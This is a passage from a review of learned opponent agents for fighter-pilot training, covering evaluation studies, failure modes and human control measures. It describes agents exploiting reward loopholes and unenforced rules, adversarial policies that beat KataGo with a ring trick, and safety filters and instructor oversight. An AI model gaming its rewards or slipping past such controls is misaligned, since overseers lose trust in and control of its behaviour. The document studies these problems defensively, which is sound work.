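This variation casts doubt on results elsewhere in the field, where researchers often report a win rate from one or two starting positions. If the performance of agents built by experienced firms varied this much between scenarios, a win rate from one scenario is a poor guide to performance in another. The blue side in AGENT also consisted of CGFs, so even a consistently high score would not have shown how the agents would perform against people. The agent of Teng and colleagues, for example, won far more often against a script than against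 experienced pilots.

### A librarian for opponents

Aptima proposed to make use of the inconsistency. A student who needs practice against head-on attacks could fly against agent A, and one who needs practice finishing off a weakened enemy could fly against agent C. An automated "librarian" would keep a catalogue of agents and pick one for each student and exercise.

Aptima described three ways for the librarian to choose an agent, and expected each to cost more and benefit training more than the one before. The first and simplest is a rule that picks the agent that performs best in the scenario, or in one part of it, so agents could swap in the middle of a fight. In the second, training experts predict which agent would challenge which kind of pilot. The third uses a statistical model that selects both the agent and the scenario and revises its choices as the student's results come in.

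The simple rule of always choosing the strongest agent fits badly with Aptima's own view of training. Freeman argues that the best opponent is just good enough to challenge the trainee, and that one that keeps overwhelming a novice is usually ineffective. The statistical model avoids this problem if someone can specify how much a given student gains from a given agent.

Choosing training sessions for a student is also a Markov decision process, but it models the student's learning instead of the fight. The state is the student's current skill, the action is the choice of a scenario and an agent, and the reward is the expected growth in skill. Nobody knows the transition function, which describes how an hour against a particular agent changes a particular student's skill. Seven agents and 72 scenarios make 504 pairings, even before dividing students by ability. Estimating the effect of each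 pairing would take thousands of training sessions, with skill measured before and after.

AFRL awarded Aptima a four-year contract to turn the librarian into a working system. In the latest public account, from late 2025, AFRL presented it as a prototype, an interactive dashboard where a user set a trainee's skill level and received a ranked list of opponents and scenarios. The ranking was based on simulated data. The dashboard therefore shows that the software can produce recommendations, but it is unknown whether pilots who follow them improve faster.

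In September 2024 and April 2025, the team tested the agents against human pilots in a portable cockpit simulator called the Deployable Tactical Trainer. The two scenarios were a dogfight with two red agents and a bomber escort by red aircraft. Because people flew the blue aircraft, the team could see how the agents coped with the small variations in flight path that a script never produces. Experts gave the agents average scores of 70 per cent or more.

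The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the laboratory gives no score for a human role-player or an ordinary scripted CGF in the same two scenarios. The agents might be nearly as good as an instructor or no better than the software they are supposed to replace. Both scenarios were also fairly simple, and the laboratory left two-against-two fights and the management of fuel and weapons for future work. It also left machine learning methods that need the testbed to run faster than real time, which would include most of the deep reinforcement learning described earlier.

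### Toubman's study with F-16 pilots

Toubman tested whether instructors would rate machine-generated opponents the same as opponents that professionals had written for the same simulator. The American scores lack such a comparison. Toubman believed the study was the first validation of its kind for machine-generated opponents in training beyond visual range.

The professionals built four finite-state machines, each controlling a team of four red fighters that began in a different formation. For each model, Toubman generated a counterpart with the same formation by dynamic scripting, the method that learns which hand-written rules to combine. Toubman made the rules by splitting the professionals' models into separate states, then added variants with altered headings, time limits or sensor readings, such as a 90-degree turn to the left where the original turned right. The red team practised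 for 40 encounters against each of two blue formations and was rewarded only for wins. The finished model contained the highest-weighted version of each rule. Toubman had switched to state machines because an earlier attempt with plain scripts produced opponents that looked indecisive.

Sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot flew against the eight models over three days. They ranged from wingmen to weapons instructors and flew in five teams of four, so a few must have flown in more than one team. They faced the models in random order and did not know which were machine-generated. Each fight lasted until one side had lost all four aircraft.

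Toubman then needed raters to judge the recordings, and a form for them to fill in. Four former instructor pilots helped to design the form and agreed that a good opponent should be challenging, aware of its situation and realistic. They hoped to tie each point on the rating scale to a specific observable event, such as a particular good or bad reaction, but could not find events that worked. The final form therefore lists eight kinds of behaviour and leaves raters to judge how often each occurred, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). A ninth item states that the red aircraft tested the blue pilots' tactical skills, and raters answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

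Four experienced instructors could recognise good opposing behaviour but could not define it as a list of observable events. Designers who write reward functions face the same difficulty.

Five serving F-16 pilots from another base, all qualified weapons instructors, rated the recordings. A trial run showed that each instructor could not watch all 33 flights in the planned three hours, so Toubman cut the set to 16 flights from two of the five teams and gave each instructor ten. The instructors watched the cockpit displays and listened to the radio. They were told how experienced the blue pilots were, because the instructors in the trial run had said they could not otherwise judge whether red had tested them.

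The intervals in the table below are for the average rating of the hand-written models minus that of the machine-generated models, so negative numbers mean the machine-generated models scored higher. Toubman reversed the scale for the fourth item so that a high score means red was a threat.

| What the instructors rated | Hand-written | Machine-generated | 90% interval for the difference | Margin | Result |
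|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red made blue change its tactical plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | −0.637 to 0.208 | 0.798 | Equivalent |
| 2. Red made blue change its plan for using missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | −0.758 to 0.234 | 0.944 | Equivalent |
| 3. Red was close enough for blue to have to reckon with it | 3.18 | 3.92 | −1.251 to −0.225 | 1.000 | Different |
| 4. Red threatened blue when blue wanted to fire | 2.26 | 2.71 | −0.866 to −0.032 | 0.800 | Undecided |
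| 5. Red reacted to blue's positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | −0.432 to 0.170 | 0.590 | Equivalent |
| 6. Red reacted to blue's weapons engagement zone | 2.75 | 3.33 | −0.953 to −0.214 | 0.725 | Different |
| 7. Red's movements were physically realistic | 3.82 | 3.70 | −0.247 to 0.483 | 0.697 | Equivalent |
| 8. Red behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | −0.448 to 0.246 | 0.677 | Equivalent |
| 9. Red tested blue's tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | −0.122 to 0.502 | 0.604 | Equivalent |

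Six items were equivalent, two differed and one was undecided. The weapons engagement zone in the sixth item is the region within which a fighter's missile can reach its target, so the machine-generated opponents were more likely to respond when blue was in a position to shoot them. They also came close enough to affect the engagement more often. Toubman takes both differences as signs of a more challenging opponent. That interpretation is reasonable, but the instructors did not think the extra pressure tested the pilots better, and the machine-generated models scored slightly lower on the ninth item.

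### How the equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test measures whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that two averages are the same. A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the averages are close or that there are too few data to tell. Someone who rated only one flight by Heron's agent and one by a target that flies in a straight line would almost certainly get this result.

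The fourth item shows how this can mislead. The machine-generated models scored 0.45 points higher, but an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who relied on that test alone could have reported no significant difference, even though the best estimate was a gap of nearly half a point.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the averages differ by at least some margin δ, and the data have to show that they don't:

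$$-\delta < \mu_{\text{hand-written}} - \mu_{\text{machine}} < \delta$$

Toubman used the two one-sided tests method, which checks each end of this range separately. With a 5 per cent risk of error at each end, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

The first item covers how often the models made blue change its plan. The averages are 3.04 and 3.25, a difference of −0.21. The interval for this difference, −0.637 to 0.208, lies entirely inside the margin of −0.798 to 0.798, so Toubman counts the models as equivalent on this item.

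For the third item, the difference is −0.74, with an interval from −1.251 to −0.225. The lower end falls outside the margin of 1.000, so the true difference could exceed one point and the item fails the equivalence test. Failing does not prove that the models differ, so Toubman also ran an ordinary significance test. It gave a p-value of 0.020, and the item counts as different. The fourth item remains undecided because it failed the equivalence test but showed no significant difference in the ordinary test.

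Everything depends on the margin. In medicine, a regulator may prescribe one. Nobody had done so for enemy fighters, and there was no earlier study to take one from, so Toubman used a formula that the linguist Tom Juzek had derived from simulations:

$$\delta = 4.58\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings and n is the number of ratings per group, on average 26 for the first item. (The thesis prints the formula without the square root, but its margins fit this version.)

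This formula made Toubman's equivalence test only a little stricter than "no significant difference", the standard it was supposed to improve on. The standard error, which measures how far a difference between two averages is likely to be off by chance, is about 1.41 s/√n. The margin therefore always extends about 3.2 standard errors on each side, whatever is being rated. The 90 per cent interval extends about 1.7 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, so an item passes if that difference is smaller than about 1.6 standard errors. In an ordinary test, a difference counts as significant at about 2.0 standard errors.

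The margin also grows when there are fewer data. With a quarter as many ratings, the margin for the first item would have been about 1.6 points, wide enough for "rarely" and "often" to count as nearly the same. The margin should depend on how large a difference matters to an instructor, and someone should set it before the flights. If the instructors had chosen half a point, three of the nine items (the fifth, seventh and eighth) would still count as equivalent. The ninth would miss by 0.002, and the first two would fail clearly.

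### How far the ratings can be trusted

The instructors agreed with one another only moderately. Toubman measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters rank everything identically and close to 0 if their ratings have nothing in common. It came to 0.65, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.49 to 0.77. This figure describes the average of all five instructors. The standard formula for converting it to a single rater gives

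$$\frac{0.651}{5 - 4 \times 0.651} \approx 0.27$$

so one instructor's opinion of one flight is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an opponent. A training centre that asks its most senior pilot to try a new agent and approve it is relying on just such an opinion.

The instructors also had complaints about the form. Several found the item on physically realistic movement unclear or said they had no way to judge it, and it received the fewest answers. Some noted that they had been trained to work with measurable quantities, while the form asked for their gut feeling. They also accepted that nobody would have needed their judgement if the behaviour could be measured.

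Most items have 52 ratings, but these come from five instructors who watched 16 flights by two teams, with only two flights per model. If one blue team happened to fly badly against one model, several instructors would have rated the same bad flight. The statistical test treats the ratings as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. Toubman acknowledges that there were few raters and that the form had been checked only informally.

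Even a perfect match with the existing hand-written models would be a modest achievement. Researchers turned to learning because opponents of this kind are predictable. The instructors gave the hand-written models 2.86 for intelligence, a little below "sometimes", and 2.07, about "rarely", for making blue change its plan for using missiles. The machine-generated models also inherited most of their rules from the hand-written models they were compared with, so some similarity was built in.

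Matching the existing opponents is still useful in practice. If instructors rate four new opponents about as highly as the four they have, a training centre can use all eight and give students twice the variety. Toubman recommends this as a way to gain experience with generated models. But the generated opponents may have limits. One instructor, unaware that a machine had produced the manoeuvres, said that some were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no apparent tactical advantage.

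Toubman concludes that the models are valid "to a moderate extent" and declines to express the result of six items out of nine as a percentage. Because the margin was generous, "promising" would be a safer word. His conclusion also applies only to models built from readable rules. Agents trained with deep reinforcement learning have far more freedom to behave strangely, and nobody has reported testing such an agent with the same procedure.

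### Stricter and looser expert tests

How informative expert judgement is depends on the standard the experts apply. Teng and colleagues had pilots rate their agents on qualities such as predictability, skill and aggression, but, as Toubman notes, did not explain why they chose those qualities or which scores would be desirable. A very aggressive opponent, for example, might suit some lessons but not others.

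Air traffic control has a stricter way of testing AI agents. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, assess agents with the simulator exercises that trainee controllers must pass. A regulator has certified the curriculum, and expert instructors take part in the assessment. The researchers therefore do not have to invent their own measures of good performance, which they argue have often had little to do with the real job. The result is also easy to interpret, because people already know what a human who passes is allowed to do.

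An air force could do something similar by having instructors grade a red agent on the forms they use for human pilots. Toubman suggests a step in this direction, adding the official list of competencies for F-16 pilots to the rating form. But while a controller who passes the exam is ready for the job, a pilot or agent that fights superbly may still be a bad training opponent. The grading would therefore have to cover the role-player's skills, such as flying like a particular enemy and giving a weak student a chance.

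Companies are also making user acceptance a formal goal. BAE Systems' *Could we create an AI-driven tactics engine* (2025) describes a project inspired by the AlphaDogfight Trials. Two of its four success criteria are that trainees and instructors find the tactics credible and that the engine is quick to train when real tactics change. Few academic projects test the second. Credibility is a sensible minimum, because trainees who think an opponent is silly may stop taking the exercise seriously, but it reflects users' opinion of the opponent and does not measure trainees' progress.

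Researchers in cyber defence have tried to get closer to measuring learning by using a questionnaire. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system that generates attack scenarios for large exercises, compares AI-made scenarios with human-made ones on believability, challenge, engagement and perceived learning. Participants answer 12 questions on seven-point scales, and the researchers test for equivalence, as Toubman did. Perceived learning is the participants' own sense of how far their understanding has developed. Air combat researchers could easily add this measure to their studies, but it can be wrong. For example, a pilot who beats an opponent by exploiting a quirk in its software may feel that the session went very well even if they learned little from it.

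### Do trainees learn more?

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign half the trainees to train against learned opponents and half against scripted ones, keeping the instructors, hours and scenarios the same. Everyone would take a test before and after the training. The opponent in the final test should be one that neither group has met, preferably a human. If it were the scripted CGF, the group that had trained against it would have an advantage from familiarity rather than skill.

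Toubman considered a trial of this kind early on but abandoned it. The trainees' improvement would have depended on which task the researchers chose, how they measured performance and how they scheduled the training, and Toubman had no good way to decide any of these. The choice of task alone could determine the outcome. For example, learned opponents might be much better for practising decisions under pressure but make no difference to learning how to operate a radar.

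The other obstacle is the number of flights. Freeman estimated that even a small design would need 600 trials. That total could come from 30 trainees, ten at each of three skill levels, each flying against four agents in five scenarios. Military simulators and their pilots are rarely free for that long. AFRL runs research weeks in which F-16 and F-22 pilots fly linked simulators against computer-generated opponents, averaging six missions a day for two to four days. At 12 to 24 missions a week, 600 missions would take 25 to 50 such weeks. Three F-22 pilots and six F-16 pilots attended the February 2025 week.

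A trial that compares only one learned opponent with one scripted opponent needs fewer flights but still many people. If the learned opponent improved trainees' scores by half a standard deviation, a substantial benefit, the usual formula gives about 63 trainees in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Toubman's study had 17 pilots. Testing trainees beforehand reduces the number needed, because researchers can then allow for differences in ability. Having everyone train against both opponents in turn would reduce it further, but pilots would carry what they learned from the first opponent into the second half, making the effects of the two opponents harder to separate.

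Researchers in other fields run such trials with students. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes one on collision rules for ships. Thirty university students took a ten-question test in a simulator. Fifteen of them, chosen at random, then practised with a trainer that adapted the difficulty to their performance, while the other 15 used one that stayed at novice level. After a second test, the groups swapped trainers so that everyone could compare the two in a survey. The session took about 90 minutes.

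Testing the librarian would require almost the same trial, with opponents in place of traffic situations. It could again start with students on desktop simulators, who are much easier to recruit than fighter pilots and could show whether matching the opponent to the learner helps beginners at all. The result might not apply to experienced pilots, who need clever opponents most according to the Swedish survey. Groups of 15 would also reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, without adjusting for scores on the first test.

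*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an AI coach trained by reinforcement learning. People learn to fly a simulated racing drone through a series of gates under three conditions, all with the same simulator, track, controls, visual cues and spoken feedback. Studies of air combat opponents should take the same precaution, because a new AI opponent often arrives with a new simulator, better graphics and an enthusiastic development team, and any of these might improve training even if the agent did not. However, the drone study concerns a coach, which helps the learner, while an opponent tries to win.

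Recent work on air combat agents has brought people into the loop without measuring the agents' effect on training. Selmonaj and Schneider's link to VR-Forces makes sessions with learned agents possible, which is a precondition for measuring that effect. The work presented at ITEC in 2025 added a set of scenarios for assessing the behaviour of its red agents. In both cases, people served as opponents to test the agent. Gorton and colleagues judged in 2024 that there is a long way to go from adequate behaviour in test scenarios to agents that improve pilot training, and this still seems right.

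The US Air Force may be in the best position to close this gap, because it already collects much of the necessary data. During the research weeks, software records each pilot's performance, and surveys record workload and stress. AFRL uses the results to look for changes in performance over the week. It could run a slow but genuine trial by randomly assigning scripted opponents to some weeks and learned ones to others, and ending every week with the same missions against human adversaries. The laboratory already plans to have pilots fly against crewed opponents in some of these events.

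Data of this kind could help to build agents as well as to approve or reject finished ones. Toubman recommends finding out which features of an opponent's behaviour help trainees learn, and writing those features into the reward function. A learning algorithm could then optimise an opponent directly for its training value.

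## How learned behaviour fails and how people keep control of it

A learned opponent can pass its tests and still do something absurd while training a student. In a simulator, the main harm is bad training. The student may waste an hour, form a false idea of how enemies fight, or learn a trick that works only against that opponent. Physical safety becomes an issue when real aircraft join the exercise, because a pilot chasing a simulated fighter can fly into the ground.

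### Switching between attack and defence

Before the study with Dutch F-16 pilots, Toubman generated opponents that ran on plain scripts, in which any rule can take effect whenever its condition holds. If a red fighter was attacking one blue aircraft while being attacked by another, it switched back and forth between attacking and defending itself.

Small movements by the two blue aircraft were triggering red's offensive and defensive rules in turn. Suppose, with invented figures, that red defends itself when an attacker is within 30 km and otherwise attacks. If the second blue aircraft weaves between 29.8 and 30.2 km, red reverses its turn each time that aircraft crosses the 30 km threshold. An instructor who read the two rules separately would probably approve both.

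Toubman notes that this flickering may have been quite effective in automated simulations, so a reward for winning would not have discouraged it. But Toubman considered it unacceptable for training people because it looked so unlike human flying.

Toubman solved the problem by having the algorithm generate finite-state machines, in which attack and defence can be separate states. Red could start defending when an attacker comes within 30 km and stop only when the attacker is more than 40 km away, so a weave of 400 metres would no longer make Red switch back and forth. The two distances must differ, because a state machine that used 30 km for both would switch as much as the script.

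Neural networks could have the same problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist that switches between specialised policies during a fight. When two policies look almost equally good, a tiny change in the inputs could change which one the agent chooses. A minimum time between switches would prevent this, but would also delay switches the agent needs to make quickly.

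### Flawed rewards and familiar opponents

Agents also learn unwanted behaviour from mistakes in the scoring. Heron's agent flew within 100 feet of its opponent because its simulated contest did not enforce the distance rule that real pilots must follow. DeMay and colleagues, who organised that contest, warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. For their own agents, they preferred to start with easy tasks and gradually make them harder.

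Even a simple reward for winning can have a loophole. In their 2016 experiment, Toubman and colleagues ended each fight as soon as a missile hit any aircraft, assuming that the outnumbered survivor would flee. The pair of learning agents won if it scored that hit. Because nothing after the first hit counted, the reward did not penalise the pair for taking a shot that left it defenceless against a missile already on its way. It is unknown whether the agents exploited this, but designers should expect some agent to exploit such a loophole eventually.

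Overfitting means learning to beat the opponents met in training instead of learning to fight well. In the same experiment, the pair adapted to one enemy tactic for 50 encounters before the enemy switched to another. The pair's win rate dropped immediately and mostly stayed between 40 and 60 per cent. It first peaked again after about 30 encounters with the new tactic, or more than two hours of simulation. That peak may be partly luck, but the drop occurred whichever tactic came first. An agent that had stopped learning would not have recovered.

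DeMay and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting by storing earlier versions of their agent and having the newest one fight a mixture of them, with stronger versions appearing more often. This gives the agent more varied opponents, but they are all versions of the same agent, so they may share a weakness that none of them exploits.

An agent may also act unpredictably in a situation unlike any it met in training, because an ordinary policy network always returns an action, even when the situation is unfamiliar, without flagging it. People may not notice the unfamiliarity either. In 2014, Toubman and colleagues found that two learning fighters took an average of 22 encounters to start winning half their fights against a defender that fired only at close range. They took 59 when the defender flew the same patrol in the opposite direction, which would look like the same exercise to an instructor.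 The results varied widely between runs, and the researchers could not tell whether this was an artefact.

### Why a high win rate can hide a weakness

The best evidence of hidden weaknesses comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to its weights.

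Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games, although KataGo was playing at a setting that the researchers judged much stronger than the best humans. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

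One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make victory impossible. People have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

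Rock-paper-scissors, a simpler game, shows why an average win rate can miss such a flaw. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose at random, this player breaks even, as a perfect player would. But an opponent who notices the habit and always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter.

Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, defines it as the average of what each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply:

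$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of players, and g_i is the most that player i could raise their average score by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. Exploitability is zero only if no player can gain by switching. If two players both favour rock as above, each averages zero but could average 0.25 by always playing paper, so the exploitability is 0.25.

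A computer can find the best reply to an agent's strategy exactly in a small game, but not in Go or air combat. In those cases, researchers train an adversary against the agent and measure how often it wins. The agent may be more exploitable than this test suggests, because a better adversary might exist.

Suppose a red agent always loses when its opponent makes a slow, low turn at the start, and opponents do this in one of every 200 test fights. The flaw lowers the agent's measured win rate by at most half a percentage point. But a student who discovers it can win every time by flying that turn, and can tell the rest of the squadron.

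Students may never find an agent's deepest flaws, and a flaw that no student finds does little harm to training. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and nobody is known to have found the ring trick before the adversary did. But air combat agents have had far less scrutiny than KataGo, and trainees already find weaknesses in scripted opponents.

### What later defences achieved

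KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which an opponent was setting the trap. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated version of KataGo. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching more deeply. The adversary still used the ring trick, with slight changes.

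Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence after much more training, along with two others.

| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practise from trap positions | The original adversary never wins | One adversary wins 91% with a different trick; another wins 56% with a larger ring, even against very deep search |
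| Nine rounds in which an adversary attacks and KataGo learns to defend | KataGo loses only a few per cent of games | A new adversary wins 81%, using less than 5% of the defended program's computing |
| Replace the type of neural network | Not trained against attacks | Ring attacks still work |

The 91 per cent result is an example of strange behaviour in an unfamiliar position. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing.

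The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. But it learned to resist particular versions of the ring trick without learning the general idea, which people can easily explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore such positions. If so, air combat agents trained by self-play may have similar gaps.

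League training uses a population of agents, some of which may specialise in exploiting the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that league training and a related method generally produce policies that are harder to exploit than those trained as a single player. But an adversary trained with PPO eventually won more than half its games against every policy tested.

A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attacker configurations and found that attacker settings effective against one defence often failed against the others. Some earlier studies had tried only 30 attackers. The paper also reports the average result over the most damaging attacks, such as the worst 10 per cent. That figure would be more informative for a training centre than an overall average, and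 it doesn't depend on a single freak result.

A training centre therefore can't expect to buy an opponent without weaknesses. It can train an adversary against each candidate agent and watch how the adversary wins. Developers should fix or replace the agent if a student could fly the winning manoeuvre, but they can probably leave it as it is if the manoeuvre needs superhuman aim.

### Controls before a session

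The strictest control is to let an agent use only behaviour that experts have approved. Dynamic scripting does this by only recombining hand-written rules. Toubman and colleagues argue that this lets experts check the result against doctrine and ethics.

Even approved rules can be out of date, apply at the wrong moment, or combine badly, as happened with the flickering fighters. After an instructor found some of the generated opponents' manoeuvres unrealistic, Toubman suggested that developers might one day detect and remove them automatically.

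A neural network has no rulebase, but developers can block some of its actions. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of firing, a 30 per cent chance of turning and a 10 per cent chance of flying straight on. If a rule forbids firing beyond 40 km and the target is farther away than that, the software sets the probability of firing to zero and scales up the others, to 75 per cent for turning and 25 per cent for flying on. The agent cannot break the rule, but it may not have a sensible alternative to firing.

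*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies how much such restrictions can harm agents' performance. An adversary removed actions from agents that had trained by self-play in poker and other small games. In a family of simplified poker games, this did 2.2 times as much damage as removing actions at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover.

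No instructor would choose restrictions to cause as much damage as possible, but the results suggest that which actions remain at important moments matters more than how many remain. An agent can probably do without one of several cruising heights, but not without the only turn that escapes a missile. Developers should apply the restrictions both during and after training, then test whether the agent can still fight.

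Developers must also decide whether the agent keeps learning once students fly against it. If they freeze its weights, every student faces the opponent that staff tested, and instructors can compare students' results fairly. But a trick that beats the agent will also keep working. The attack by Wang and colleagues relied on this, since the adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo.

An agent that keeps learning might correct the flaw, but it might also get worse, as the learning pair in the 2016 experiment did against an opponent that had not changed. A student who keeps making the same mistake could also teach the agent a tactic that works only against that student. The agent may also behave differently by the afternoon from the version the instructor approved that morning.

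Learning between sessions is a sensible compromise. In 2014, Toubman and colleagues described stopping dynamic scripting, inspecting the rules and their weights, and extracting a fixed script that an expert can adjust. In 2016, they proposed running fast simulations between training sessions so that the opponent could adapt with little delay. Learning between sessions suits dynamic scripting because an expert can read what has changed, whereas with a neural network staff would have to repeat the tests after each update.

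### Controls during a session

A safety filter is separate software that checks each action before the simulator carries it out and replaces any that would break a fixed limit. For example, suppose a red fighter must stay above 300 metres and is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second. If it can pull out with an acceleration a of 40 metres per second squared, it follows a circle of radius v²/a, about 1,560 metres, and loses

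$$\frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos 45^\circ) \approx 460 \text{ metres}$$

The aircraft drops another 90 metres in the half-second before it responds. The filter therefore has to take over at a height of about 850 metres, because 300 metres is far too late.

This kind of filter is reliable because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, but it enforces only the limits someone thought to define. An agent can stay above 300 metres and within its g limits and still fly a useless attack. The filter also needs accurate data on the aircraft's height and speed. Students may notice that red always levels out at the same height and wait for it there.

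Wang and colleagues found that a fixed rule can stop one kind of failure without preventing another. Their first adversary had tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until doing so could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new adversary against the protected program, it discovered the ring trick.

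Instructors can set narrower limits for a particular lesson, such as a band of permitted heights, a maximum firing range or how much risk red accepts. They can also switch off individual rules in a rule-based opponent. These limits keep a strong agent from overwhelming a beginner, but each combination creates a slightly different opponent, so it is safer to offer instructors a short menu of tested settings than to let them choose any combination.

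A human on the loop monitors an autonomous system and can take over from it. In a simulator, the instructor can freeze the exercise, explain what went wrong and start again, losing a few minutes. The instructor can also fly the red aircraft by hand or switch it to a script.

These options work only if the instructor notices the problem in time. Heron's head-on attack, for example, was over too quickly for anyone to step in. Plausible but wrong tactics are even harder to catch. Frequent takeovers also bring back the manual work that learned opponents were supposed to save.

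### When real aircraft take part

In a live, virtual and constructive exercise, a computer-generated fighter is only data on a real pilot's displays, so it cannot collide with anyone, but it can lead a pilot into danger. A simulated fighter can safely dive to 100 metres, but a student chasing it at the speed and angle in the example above would need 460 metres of height to pull out. A pilot who turns hard to avoid a simulated missile might cross the path of a real aircraft that the agent has no data on.

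The safety filter has to protect the student as well as the red aircraft. It needs data on the terrain, the boundaries of the training area and the positions of all real aircraft, and it should stop the red aircraft from luring anyone towards these hazards. Pilots remain responsible for flying safely. The filter is an additional protection, and it can't account for a pilot who is tired or has misread the altitude.

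An exercise that pits real aircraft against a simulated fighter can't be paused like a simulation, because real aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If the simulated fighter froze, a pilot might keep manoeuvring around a target that no longer moved like an aircraft. A better stop command would remove the fighter from every display while a controller ended the fight by radio. The danger is different when the agent controls a real aircraft, so such test flights have carried safety pilots.

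### Logs and debriefing

After a session, a recording can show what happened. DeMay and colleagues built a viewer for the AlphaDogfight Trials that resembles the debriefing tools at two US fighter training bases. It displays the paths of both aircraft, the areas their weapons can reach, and the agent's stick, rudder and throttle commands beside its aircraft's response.

Comparing the agent's commands with the aircraft's response helps developers locate a fault. If the agent ordered a hard turn and the aircraft barely moved, developers should look at the flight controller or a mismatch between simulators. If the agent never ordered the turn, the policy is at fault. Logs should also record which version of the agent was flying and all its inputs, so developers can reproduce the failure.

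A log does not show why the policy chose an action, and it covers only the situations that came up that day. Debriefing also comes too late to stop the student practising the wrong response. The instructor can limit the damage by telling the student that no real enemy would fly that way, but only if the instructor recognises the policy's error. In Toubman's study, experienced instructors agreed only moderately about what they saw in recordings.

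### What explanation methods can show an instructor

Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a tool for explaining agents in wargames, is meant to replace much of the manual work of inspecting logs. One of its features is reward decomposition, which Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, applied to a learned fighter. The agent estimates a separate future reward for each of its goals, and the sum of these estimates determines its choice:

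$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{shot}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{safety}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{fuel}}(s,a)$$

Suppose a red fighter has two options, with the invented values below.

| Action | Getting a shot | Staying safe | Saving fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the student | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | **0.4** |
| Fly away | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent turns towards the student because it predicts a good chance of a shot and little danger (−0.1). If the student's wingman is right behind the agent, an instructor can see from the danger score, though not from the total alone, that the agent has greatly underestimated the danger, probably because it failed to take the wingman into account.

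Other methods summarise behaviour over a whole fight or answer questions about it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng) describes methods that summarise the order in which agents carry out tasks and how they cooperate, and that answer questions such as when an agent would take an action. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation methods to simulated air combat and presents them as useful for training military personnel.

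Reward decomposition shows the rewards an agent predicts, and those predictions may be wrong. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed above 99 per cent while its opponent was preparing to capture the ring. Splitting that estimate into parts would have given an observer several overoptimistic figures. An explanation can reveal a strange priority, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger that the agent has not detected.

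No known study has tested whether these explanations improve an air combat instructor's judgement. Saldiran and colleagues support their method with two worked cases, which they say show how experts and non-experts could evaluate and debug an agent. Experiments with simple games suggest that decomposed rewards help people understand what an agent prefers, but an instructor in a debriefing has less time and a much more complicated situation. A convincing explanation might also make a bad agent seem trustworthy.

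Researchers could test this cheaply with recorded fights. Instructors would watch agents with and without known flaws, half of them with explanations, and say which they would accept for a lesson. The explanations would be useful if they helped instructors reject more of the flawed agents without rejecting more of the good ones. Asking instructors whether the explanations were helpful would not show whether they had this effect.

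### Readable rules or flexible networks

The case for readable models is that they are easier to control. An instructor can find the rule behind a mistake and change it without changing the others. Toubman and colleagues argue that end users need to check behaviour against doctrine, which is hard to do with a neural network. Selmonaj and colleagues, who use neural networks, accept that a lack of explanations limits the use of these models in sensitive military settings.

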